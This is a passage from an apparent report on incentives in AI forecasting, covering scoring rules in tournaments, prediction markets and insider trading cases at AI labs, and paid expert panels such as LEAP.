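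Metaculus replies that the rule is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Suppose a forecaster averages +10 per question with a standard deviation of 50. Over m independent questions, her total has an expected value of 10m and a variance of 2,500m. The square of the expected value is 100m², so the variance becomes unimportant by comparison as m grows.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of r, the variance is 2,500m × (1 + (m − 1)r), which also grows with m² when m is large. The table shows the effect of a modest correlation of 0.2.

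| Questions | Expected total, squared | Variance if scores are independent | Variance if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 |
| 30 | 90,000 | 75,000 | 510,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 5,200,000 |
| 400 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 80,800,000 |

With independent scores, 30 questions are enough to bring the variance below the skill term, but with the correlation it stays about five times the skill term however many questions the organiser adds. 100 correlated questions reduce the variance about as much as five independent ones.

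Tournaments about AI are likely to have this problem. A forecaster who expects fast progress will tend to predict higher scores than the crowd on every benchmark question, and one strong model can make her right on most of them at once. If she wants a large prize, her best strategy is to exaggerate in the same direction on all of them, so that her scores rise and fall together. Metaculus' reweighting of correlated questions helps when several questions cover different thresholds on the same benchmark, but it probably can't remove the weaker correlation between questions about, for example, a mathematics benchmark, a coding benchmark and the release date of the next model.

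Some contests don't use the squared rule. According to a Metaculus page, the 2024 contest it ran with the blogger Scott Alexander paid fixed sums to the top five, from $1,000 for first place to $200 for fifth. On the same page, Metaculus says its other tournaments divide their prizes in ways that "align with proper scoring rules".

### Whether more questions make people honest

One reply is that enough questions will solve the problem. This idea is older than Metaculus' current rule, and many researchers took it for granted. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to analyse it for contests that give a single prize to the best total score, and found that it is not true in general.

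Their counterexample has one expert and a group of people who know nothing. The expert knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% probability, while everyone else always says 50%. She improves her chance of winning by moving her forecasts halfway towards theirs, to 30% or 70%. This reduces her expected lead but makes her less likely to lose. With honest forecasts, she beats the group only if the more likely outcome happens on more than 70% of the questions. With hedged forecasts, she needs only more than 60%. Adding questions doesn't remove the incentive to hedge.

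This disproves the general claim, but the incentive to hedge in the example is tiny. Over 32 questions, the honest expert would lose less than one time in a thousand, and few people would distort every forecast by 20 percentage points to reduce that risk.

Monroe and colleagues also have a result that favours the platforms. When two forecasters are about equally good and neither can predict the other's reports well, both will be approximately honest. The bound on their distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many questions. But adding questions can undermine the assumption that the two are evenly matched, because a small difference in skill eventually decides the contest.

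Real tournaments usually have a group of good forecasters and a long tail of weaker ones. To win, a good forecaster has to beat the best of the others, who will probably have been lucky as well as skilled. The researchers therefore expect, but haven't proved, that good forecasters will keep exaggerating. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard during a contest, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to be dishonest. This would reduce the regular feedback that supporters of public scores value.

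### Why forecasters keep their reasoning to themselves

Rankings can also discourage people from sharing what they know. If a forecaster posts a comment that improves everyone else's average log score by 0.05, her own peer score falls by 5 points, even though the crowd forecast gets better. Adding more questions doesn't remove this incentive, which affects even forecasters who always report their true beliefs.

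In 2020, Metaculus launched the Forecasting AI Progress tournament, with $50,000 in prizes. Sempere and Lawsen report that after a first round with very little activity, the organisers required every participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. Participants still knew that sharing an insight would reduce their expected winnings. One of Metaculus' ten highest-ranked forecasters said they had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share".

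The pair also counted how often the top ten commented on the questions they forecast. One person commented on 60% of them. The other nine ranged from 0.7% to 21%, and the median of all ten was 9%. These figures fit the theory but don't prove it. The top ten answered many questions, writing takes time, and there is no comparison with how often the same people would comment without a ranking. Commenting can also benefit the commenter, because others may point out a mistake. And forecasters on Good Judgment Open can see each other's probabilities, so a 100% forecast from someone with a strong record is informative even without an explanation.

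Deliberately false information is a rarer problem. In 2017, an unknown polling firm published a survey showing the musician Kid Rock leading in a US Senate race. On PredictIt, a political betting site, the price of a bet on his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. The firm denied trying to move the market. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider this an urgent problem for forecasting platforms, but thought it could become one if prizes grew. Rumours about unreleased AI models would be easy to invent.

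Metaculus' medals for popular comments create the opposite incentive. A more direct solution is to pay people partly for the accuracy of the group. Lichtendahl and Winkler designed such joint scoring rules and showed that the rules are strictly proper. Sempere and Lawsen propose a reward equal to a forecaster's own score plus the crowd's score, minus the score of a starting forecast. This works only if the organiser pays out the result directly. If the result instead determines each person's share of a fixed prize, each person again gains from the others' mistakes. Without a fixed prize, however, the organiser can't know the cost in advance, which makes the scheme unattractive to funders.

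### Contests in which honesty is the best strategy

An organiser who wants a single winner and honest forecasts has to pick the winner partly by chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and results fully determine the winner, no contest can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has a finite number of possible outcomes, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so there are always situations in which she can change her report slightly without affecting who wins.

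They therefore propose a lottery in which accuracy buys better odds. Each of n forecasters gets a score R, equal to 1 minus her Brier score, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. Her chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the others)

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how her score compares with the others' average. These adjustments cancel out, so the chances add up to 1, and none can be negative because R lies between 0 and 1. Metaculus also subtracts the others' average in its peer score, and honesty remains optimal here for the same reason. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) had already used this method to set payments.

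In the example with three people who all believe 60%, honest reports again give each a one-third chance of winning. If one of them instead reports 100%, her chance is 38.7% after a Yes and 12% after a No, which averages 28% given her 60% belief. Exaggerating therefore lowers her chance, whereas in the ordinary contest it nearly doubled it.

With several questions, the organiser can pick one at random and hold the lottery on that question alone. Honesty remains the best strategy even if the questions are closely related, as questions about AI tend to be. But with n forecasters, the best one's chance of winning can never exceed 2/n, which is 6.7% in a field of 30. If her Brier score in that field is 0.05 better than the average of the others, she has a 3.5% chance, compared with 3.3% in a raffle with equal odds. For a single question with two forecasters, the researchers prove that, under mild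 conditions, no contest that rewards honesty can pick the better forecaster more reliably than this lottery.

Their second design holds a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but very slowly. In the earlier example, one forecaster says 60% and the other says 70% for events that have a 70% chance. If both stick to these forecasts, the better forecaster has about a 98% chance of having the better total score after 340 independent questions. With the lotteries, her chance of winning is only about 57%, and it would take roughly 40,000 questions to reach 98%.

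The second design also keeps people honest only if they believe that the questions are unrelated, so that information about one doesn't help predict another. An organiser of an AI tournament can't safely assume this. The first lottery doesn't need the assumption, but entrants might not work hard for a prize awarded almost at random, and its winner could hardly claim to be the best forecaster. Organisers could avoid the choice between honesty and a deserving winner by replacing prizes for rank with a system in which each person gains or loses money according to how accurate their forecasts were.

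## The case for markets with real money, and the dispute over insiders

A trader in a prediction market can profit without finishing first. Supporters of these markets expect money to produce more accurate forecasts than points or medals do. But money also gives employees of AI labs a reason to bet on what they know, and people disagree about whether this is a benefit or a form of theft.

### How a price becomes a probability

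*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes the standard contract, which pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a lab releasing its next model by June costs 40 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects it to pay 60 cents on average, a profit of 20 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 30% can pay 60 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the lab misses the date and so is worth 70 cents to him. The first trade pushes the price up and the second pushes it down, so each trader moves the price towards what he believes. Ignoring fees, anyone who disagrees with the price has a reason to trade.

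The price also depends on how much each person bets. In a common model, traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, so they bet more when they are richer or disagree more strongly, but never risk everything. A trader with wealth w and belief q who faces a price of p then buys

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means that she buys the opposite side. Every contract needs someone on each side, so the purchases must add up to zero. This happens at only one price, which is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. If one trader has $6,000 and believes 30%, another has $3,000 and believes 60%, and a third has $1,000 and believes 90%, the price is 45 cents.

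If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by q/p. The three end up with $4,000, $4,000 and $2,000, and if they held the same beliefs about another question, its price would be 54 cents. Traders who were right have more influence over later prices because they have more money to bet. The logarithm of q/p is ln q − ln p, which is the trader's log score minus the market's. In this model, a market rewards people much as Metaculus' peer score does, except that it compares them with the price instead of with other forecasters.

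Real traders may behave differently. Crane and Strumpf use the weighted average as a benchmark, but cite a 2006 analysis in which the economist Charles Manski showed that a price need not equal the average belief. If every trader bets the same sum on whichever side looks cheap, however slightly they disagree with the price, a price of 50 cents means only that half of the traders believe the chance is above 50%. Their average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

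### Why money might help

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995) that scientists bet on disputed questions. He thought that academic institutions tended to reward people for being popular rather than right. The odds would show outsiders what the field believed, and anyone who thought they were wrong could profit by correcting them.

Part of the attraction is that people can show how sure they are by how much they bet. On Metaculus, someone who has spent a month studying a benchmark and someone who has glanced at a headline each enter one probability, and the platform has to estimate from their records whose forecast is more reliable. On a market, the second person can stay out and the first can bet heavily. Betting also makes overconfidence expensive. A commentator who announces that human-level AI will arrive next year risks little, but if he buys contracts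 on it at 30 cents and is wrong, he loses everything he paid.

Markets can also attract people whom no organiser would think to invite. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people, and *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) says this idea underlies nearly all research on prediction markets. A trader who has already bought gains when others come round to her view, so she has a reason to publish her evidence, though also a reason to publish false rumours. The peer score instead gives forecasters a reason to withhold their evidence.

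None of this works if there is nobody to trade with, which is a common problem for narrow questions about AI. Hanson's solution, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), was an automated trader that always offers a price. Anyone who moves the price from p to r and holds on until the end receives

b × (ln r − ln p)

if the event happens, and b × (ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p)) if it doesn't. With b set at $1,000, moving the price from 50% to 80% earns $470 for a Yes and loses $916 for a No. This is the log score again, so a trader who cares only about expected profit should move the price to exactly what she believes. The organiser pays for the information but can't lose more than b × ln 2, or $693, if the price starts at 50%. Manifold also uses an automated trader, with a different formula.

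### Money against points and polls

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, compared a real-money market, TradeSports, with a play-money market, NewsFutures, on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. The researchers speculated that real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but that play money weights opinions better, because a play-money trader can get rich only by having been right before, while a real-money trader may have a high salary.

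Football is a favourable test for play money, since anyone can copy a bookmaker's odds for free. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of play-money markets on whether people achieve their own goals, cites later research in which real money improved accuracy for events outside sport. Questions about AI probably fall between these two cases. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark results from published trends, but predicting release dates takes more research.

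*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared market trading with stated probabilities on 261 questions in the IARPA tournament, with more than 2,400 people randomly assigned to one method or the other. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But forecasters who stated probabilities in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for underconfidence. Their advantage was largest early in long questions. The two methods were statistically tied in the later comparison of superforecasters with ordinary forecasters described above.

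Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?*, asked traders to state a probability each time they placed a trade. Combining these probabilities using formulas that had worked before gave forecasts at least as accurate as the market price, and a mixture of the two was more accurate than the price alone. This counts against the view that people's statements tell us little unless they stake money on them, because the traders' stated probabilities contained information that their trades had not put into the price. However, the traders used play money, so the results show that trading does not by itself produce more accurate forecasts than asking people for probabilities, but they don't show what real money would have added.

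Evidence on large sums comes mostly from elections. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by a university, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Polls are a fairly easy benchmark to beat, since a poll taken in June measures support in June, not the expected result in November.

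Statistical models that turn polls into forecasts are harder to beat. Crane and Strumpf compared them with market prices during the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign, using trading records that Kalshi supplied. In the national race, the markets without tight limits on bets did better than three poll-based models, with Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 against 0.241 to 0.252. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in all seven battleground states.

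These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a constant forecast of 58% for the winner scores 0.176, so most of the national gap exists because the markets leaned modestly towards Donald Trump, who won. If he had lost, the 58% forecast would have scored 0.336. He also won all seven battleground states, but those results are closely related, so they add much less evidence than seven independent questions would.

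The trading records are more informative about how real money affects a market. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, and most of the money came from areas that voted heavily Democratic. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of their home area. This fits the theory that a few active, unsentimental traders set the price while everyone else bets on what they would like to happen. On PredictIt in 2016, where the limit restricted how much such traders could bet, people's bets followed their party more closely. If the theory also holds for markets on AI, they could be well calibrated even if most of their users were enthusiasts.

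Such a market would still need enough money to interest the professionals. In 24 House races that drew less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored worse than a poll-based model (0.241 against 0.192). *Price as Focal Point* (2026) also reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, in which 93% of PredictIt's markets and 78% of Kalshi's predicted outcomes better than chance. The platforms listed different questions, so the gap doesn't show that limits improve accuracy, but it does make it hard to argue that more money always means better forecasts.

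### What people bet on about AI

Polymarket and Kalshi mostly list AI questions that resolve within weeks or months, because traders don't like to tie up their money for years. Manifold's users can create a market on almost anything, including whether human-level AI will arrive by a date decades away. Model release dates suit the real-money sites well. Struct's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released on November 25 2025?* reproduces the rules of one contract on a Google model. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join would count as a release, but private access or another version of Gemini 2.5 would not.

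Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, so this contract paid nothing. Someone who expected the model in the second half of November understood the pace of Google's work quite well, but could still have lost their whole stake by betting on the wrong day. Contracts on single dates mainly reward knowledge of a company's release schedule, which is little help in predicting how capable its next model will be.

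Another popular question is which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. Polymarket and Kalshi have both settled it using the public ranking on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena). Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site calculates each model's rating from these votes. Traders are therefore forecasting popularity with the site's visitors, and a model can lead the ranking without being the best at mathematics or programming.

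Because the ranking is based on votes, a trader could try to change it. On Arena's scale, a model with a 5-point lead wins about 50.7% of its direct comparisons with the runner-up. If the runner-up has won half of 20,000 votes against equally strong models, only about 300 extra wins would close the gap.

The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but this is a weak defence. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking if the site had no protection against automated voting. A bigger obstacle is that the site chooses which models each voter compares. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) estimates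 that any one model appears in about 1% of comparisons, so 300 useful votes could take 30,000 attempts. But votes between two other models also shift the target's relative rating slightly, and in the paper's simulations a few hundred well-chosen votes of this kind were enough to improve a model's rank.

A trader who managed to buy 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each would pay $10,000 and gain $40,000 if his company came first, so he could spend more than a dollar on each of 30,000 attempts and still profit. Arena's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on defences that raise the cost, such as login requirements and tests to block bots. Nobody seems to have documented a trader rigging the votes to win a bet, but the risk is largest when the top two models are nearly level, which is also when the market is most interesting.

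### Whether insiders make forecasts better

An insider can profit without rigging the outcome. If an employee knows that her lab will release a model on Thursday, and a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 18 cents, she can make 82 cents on each one. Her buying also improves the forecast. If it raises the price to 60 cents, the price's Brier score falls from 0.67 to 0.16 (lower is better). Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that in 2025 Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

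However, the public may get this information late. An insider earns more if the price stays low while she is buying, so she has a reason to trade quietly and to wait until she is certain. Learning a release date two days early is of very little use to someone planning around AI progress. The late trades still improve the market's average score, so a good record on release dates may partly reflect leaks. If it does, it is no reason to trust the same market's price on a question that nobody inside a lab can answer.

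When an insider's trades make the price more accurate, the traders on the other side lose money. A standard model by Glosten and Milgrom (1985) shows how other traders protect themselves. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, insiders who know the answer place 10% of all orders, and everyone else buys or sells at random. A professional trader who will buy from or sell to anyone can expect 55% of the orders she receives to be buy orders if the answer is Yes, and 45% if it is No. A buy order is therefore evidence for Yes, and she has to charge 55 cents to break even. For the same reason, she can pay only 45 cents when somebody wants to sell. If insiders place 30% of the orders, the two prices become 65 and 35 cents. An outsider whose research puts the chance at 60% would buy at 55 cents but not at 65, so at the higher price the research doesn't affect the market price.

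Insiders can thus make a market more accurate in the last few days but less accurate in the months before, when careful outsiders could have contributed most. The size of each effect in AI markets is unknown. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who separated skill from luck with a test that randomises the direction of trades. About 3% of accounts, or some 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The study identified 1,950 accounts that were possibly using non-public information. Most of the accounts that make Polymarket accurate therefore seem to belong to skilled outsiders, although a few well-informed insiders could have a large effect on any single question.

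Contracts on AI release dates are especially exposed to insider trading. The same paper reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. Hundreds of people may know a lab's launch schedule, and many AI release contracts are probably small enough for one person to move the price.

### The OpenAI and Google cases

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report, OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. The company said its policies forbid staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

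The same report included an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspicious. The positions were bets on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and on whether Sam Altman would remain OpenAI's chief executive. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. In November 2023, a new account made more than $16,000 by betting that Altman would return after the board removed him, and never traded again.

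Nobody has shown that OpenAI staff owned the accounts. Unusual Whales looked for features such as a new account and a large bet, which some lucky outsiders will also have. A journalist, a business partner or a friend of an employee could also have known about the browser. Still, it is hard to explain by luck alone why 13 new accounts chose the same side within two days.

The case against a Google engineer involves more money but is unrelated to AI progress. On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The office alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used internal data to bet on Google's annual list of popular searches, risking about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and making about $1.2 million. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will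 Test US Insider Trading Reach* puts the number of contracts at more than 20.

According to LexBlog's summary of the complaint, Spagnuolo looked at the data on about 27 November and three hours later bet that the singer D4vd would be among the five most-searched people, at a price implying a chance of about 18%. He also bet that D4vd would come first, which the market price implied was almost impossible. Both bets were correct. But WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* reports that he had allegedly backed Kendrick Lamar earlier, when the internal figures still favoured Lamar. If so, his first trades would have moved the price away from the correct outcome. Employees who bet on a lab's planned launch date also risk moving the price the wrong way, because launches can be delayed.

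Google placed Spagnuolo on leave and called such bets a serious breach of its policies. In September, he asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers did not outright deny that he had used internal information. They argued that the contracts were ordinary bets outside US commodities law, that the United States had no authority over a foreigner using a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

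### What the rules now forbid

US commodities law allows some trading on private knowledge. A farmer may trade on what he knows about his own harvest, and a company may generally trade on its own plans. The offence is misappropriation, which means using information in breach of a duty to its source. A lab employee who has promised to keep launch dates secret breaches such a duty if she bets on them, but an outsider does not if he has worked out the date from public job adverts and software updates.

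A judge first applied this principle to prediction markets on 26 October 2026, in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of betting on a military operation in Venezuela with advance knowledge of it. He has pleaded not guilty. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge refused to dismiss the charges and held that the ban on misappropriation covers commodities trading. She left open whether his contracts were "swaps", a type of financial contract covered by the law. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) says prosecutors will have to show a link to a possible financial, economic or commercial consequence.

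That test should be easier to meet for a contract on a major AI release than for one on a list of popular searches, since a release can move share prices. On the separate question of wire fraud, Legal 500 notes that, under an earlier appeals ruling, a company's confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. Launch dates and unpublished benchmark scores would probably qualify, because competitors would want them.

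The platforms have become stricter as well. WCBI reports that Polymarket rewrote its rules to bar people from trading on events when they may hold confidential information or could influence the outcome. Kalshi banned two people for insider trading in February 2026. According to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Its staff compare suspicious accounts with employment records and social media, and PYMNTS reports that Kalshi plans to make some users disclose their employer.

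The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has moved in the same direction. Its draft rule on reporting would have made exchanges record every customer's occupation and employer, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*. The commission published the final version on 23 November 2026. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) says that the rule comes with guidance on information that identifies traders, and that some requirements start no earlier than July 2027. On 4 December the CFTC finalised another rule, in which it asserts its power to approve certain disputed contracts. Keely (2026), in *CFTC Rule Adds New Twist To Prediction Markets' Legal Brawl*, expects this rule could complicate the fight over sports betting and prompt Congress to step in.

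Rules like these work best on an exchange that knows who its customers are. The trades in the Google case allegedly took place on Polymarket's international site, where accounts are pseudonymous and which is officially closed to Americans. Investigators can trace payments, but an account that makes $16,000 once and disappears may not be worth investigating. Employers can forbid the bets, as OpenAI and Google do, though a ban keeps well-informed people out of the market. Some companies, including Google, have run internal markets, which use employees' knowledge without taking money from outsiders. An organiser who wants expert knowledge in a public forecast can choose the forecasters by name, ask who employs them and pay them for their work.

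## The case for paying an invited panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits experts in this way for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025. The institute points out that officials who want to know how fast AI will progress already consult prominent computer scientists, economists, lab employees and think-tank researchers. They can't learn what any of these groups believes from a Metaculus forecast, because nobody knows how many of each are in the crowd. They can't learn it from a market price either, because the price combines all traders' beliefs and gives most weight to whoever bet most.

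Leaderboards are unlikely to attract prominent experts. A well-known professor gains little from a medal and could damage her reputation by doing badly. Tetlock had to promise his political experts anonymity before they would take part.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary surveys of experts have two problems. Forecasting is hard work, and busy people give surveys little time. Even those who think carefully may use their answers to express what they want to happen instead of what they expect. To address these problems, the institute asks questions with checkable answers, supplies the relevant past data, pays people for their time and rewards them for accuracy.

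### Who is on the panel, and what they earn

A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twelve had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute weights the answers so that the respondents resemble the list of people it first invited. It also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

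Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions. Panellists give a probability or, for quantities, usually their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and explain each forecast in writing. In the first three waves they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, more than 600,000 of them by experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, in spring 2026. Repeating a question can therefore show whether individuals have changed their minds, which surveying different people each time can't do.

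The institute pays experts $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and superforecasters half as much.

| Group | Flat pay per survey | Median time spent | Pay per hour at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The true hourly rates are probably lower, because the timer stops when somebody leaves the survey page, even to look something up. Still, 44 minutes is long for a survey, whereas the research organisation Pew aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its main opinion survey. Murphy and colleagues excluded only two experts for low effort, defined as averaging under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per rationale.

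Superforecasters spent twice as long on the questions as experts did, for half the money. Their rationales were also longer, with 47% running to over 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The fee is not what makes them careful. A flat fee can persuade a busy expert to take part, but it gives her no reason to spend longer on the questions.

### The prizes for accuracy

LEAP therefore adds prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules. It uses the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates of a quantity. For percentiles it uses a rule called the S-score. If a forecaster says that r is her α-quantile (α is 0.25 for the 25th percentile) and the outcome is x, her penalty is

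α × (x − r) if the outcome is above r

(1 − α) × (r − x) if the outcome is below r

Suppose a panelist puts her 25th percentile for a benchmark result at 30%. Her penalty is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points if the result is 40%, and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points if it is 20%. Raising her number by one percentage point adds 0.75 to her penalty if the result is lower than her number and subtracts 0.25 if it is higher. If F is the probability she assigns to a lower result, her expected penalty changes by 0.75F − 0.25(1 − F) = F − 0.25. She can therefore reduce her expected penalty by raising her number when F is below 25% or lowering it when F is above 25%, so she does best by reporting her true 25th percentile.

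These rules guarantee honesty only if the money rises linearly with the score. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, warning that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Their appendix on scoring doesn't give the prize amounts or the formula for converting scores into money, and they leave the full method to later updates. It refers to a respondent's "chance of winning a prize", which sounds more like a contest than a payment for every point.

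The institute also adjusts scores to compare hard questions with easy ones, usually by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Subtracting the panel's average score doesn't distort forecasts, for the same reason that the peer score is proper, but dividing by the standard deviation of the panel's scores could.

For example, suppose half the panel gives an event a 10% chance and half gives it 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation makes an error count four times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would get her best expected score by reporting about 6%. The institute could avoid this by fixing the divisor before the outcome is known, and it may already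 do so.

### Surveys that pay only for time

Most earlier surveys of AI experts did not reward accuracy. The best known are those by the research group AI Impacts, from 2016, 2022 and 2023 (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers. According to Murphy and colleagues, respondents received payments for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

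Answers to such surveys can depend heavily on the wording. The 2023 survey gave different respondents different descriptions of human-level AI, which produced the 69-year gap in median dates mentioned earlier. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. These differences may be a sign of hasty answers, which a reward for accuracy could discourage.

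But accuracy prizes would have done little to improve the answers to these questions. Nobody can collect a prize for predicting human extinction, and few people will work harder today for a small payment in 2047. LEAP has the same difficulty. Its first wave included a question about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. LEAP told respondents that this question would never resolve and offered prizes only for good rationales. Rewriting a question so that it can be scored may also change its meaning. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (titotal, 2025) gives an example, a question about the panel's future opinion whose results the institute first reported as the probability of a scenario.

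The institute doesn't always pay for accuracy either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters on how AI will affect the US economy by 2030 and 2050. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, for five to ten hours, and experts could also win one of ten $500 prizes for the best rationales. The paper lists no payment for accuracy, yet respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. People can evidently be persuaded to work hard on forecasts without a scoring rule, although time spent is a poor measure of honesty.

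### Does paying by a proper rule produce honesty?

The main evidence behind LEAP's prizes is an experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) that randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. One group predicted measurable outcomes under a proper scoring rule, while another earned rewards for predicting what other forecasters would say. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. Murphy and colleagues cite this as evidence that forecasts are more accurate under proper scoring rules than with no incentive.

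However, people can become more accurate by working harder or by reporting their beliefs more honestly, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The group that predicted other people's forecasts did just as well, even though it wasn't rewarded for matching the outcome. This suggests that the gain came from giving people a clear goal and a reason to pursue it, and perhaps not from the properties of a proper scoring rule.

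To test honesty separately, researchers need to know what a forecaster actually believes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, could check this in the laboratory because they told their subjects the true odds before asking for a probability. They studied the binarized scoring rule, which economists regard as one of the best available. It pays a fixed prize and uses the Brier score to set the chance of winning it. With a reported probability of p, the chance is

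1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens

1 − p² if it does not

Because there is only one prize, even people who dislike risk should want the best chance of winning it, and an honest report provides that. In the experiment, explaining these incentives made people less honest. In the working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false when subjects had full information about the payments, and only 15% of subjects consistently told the truth. Subjects were most truthful when the researchers withheld the payment numbers.

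The false reports leaned towards 50%, and the arithmetic may explain why. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%. Someone who reports 20% has a 36% chance of winning if the event happens and a 96% chance if it doesn't. If she reports 30% instead, these become 51% and 91%. This lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because the event is four times as likely not to happen as to happen. The mistake is small, and it is easy to make because the possible gain of 15 points is larger than the possible loss of five.

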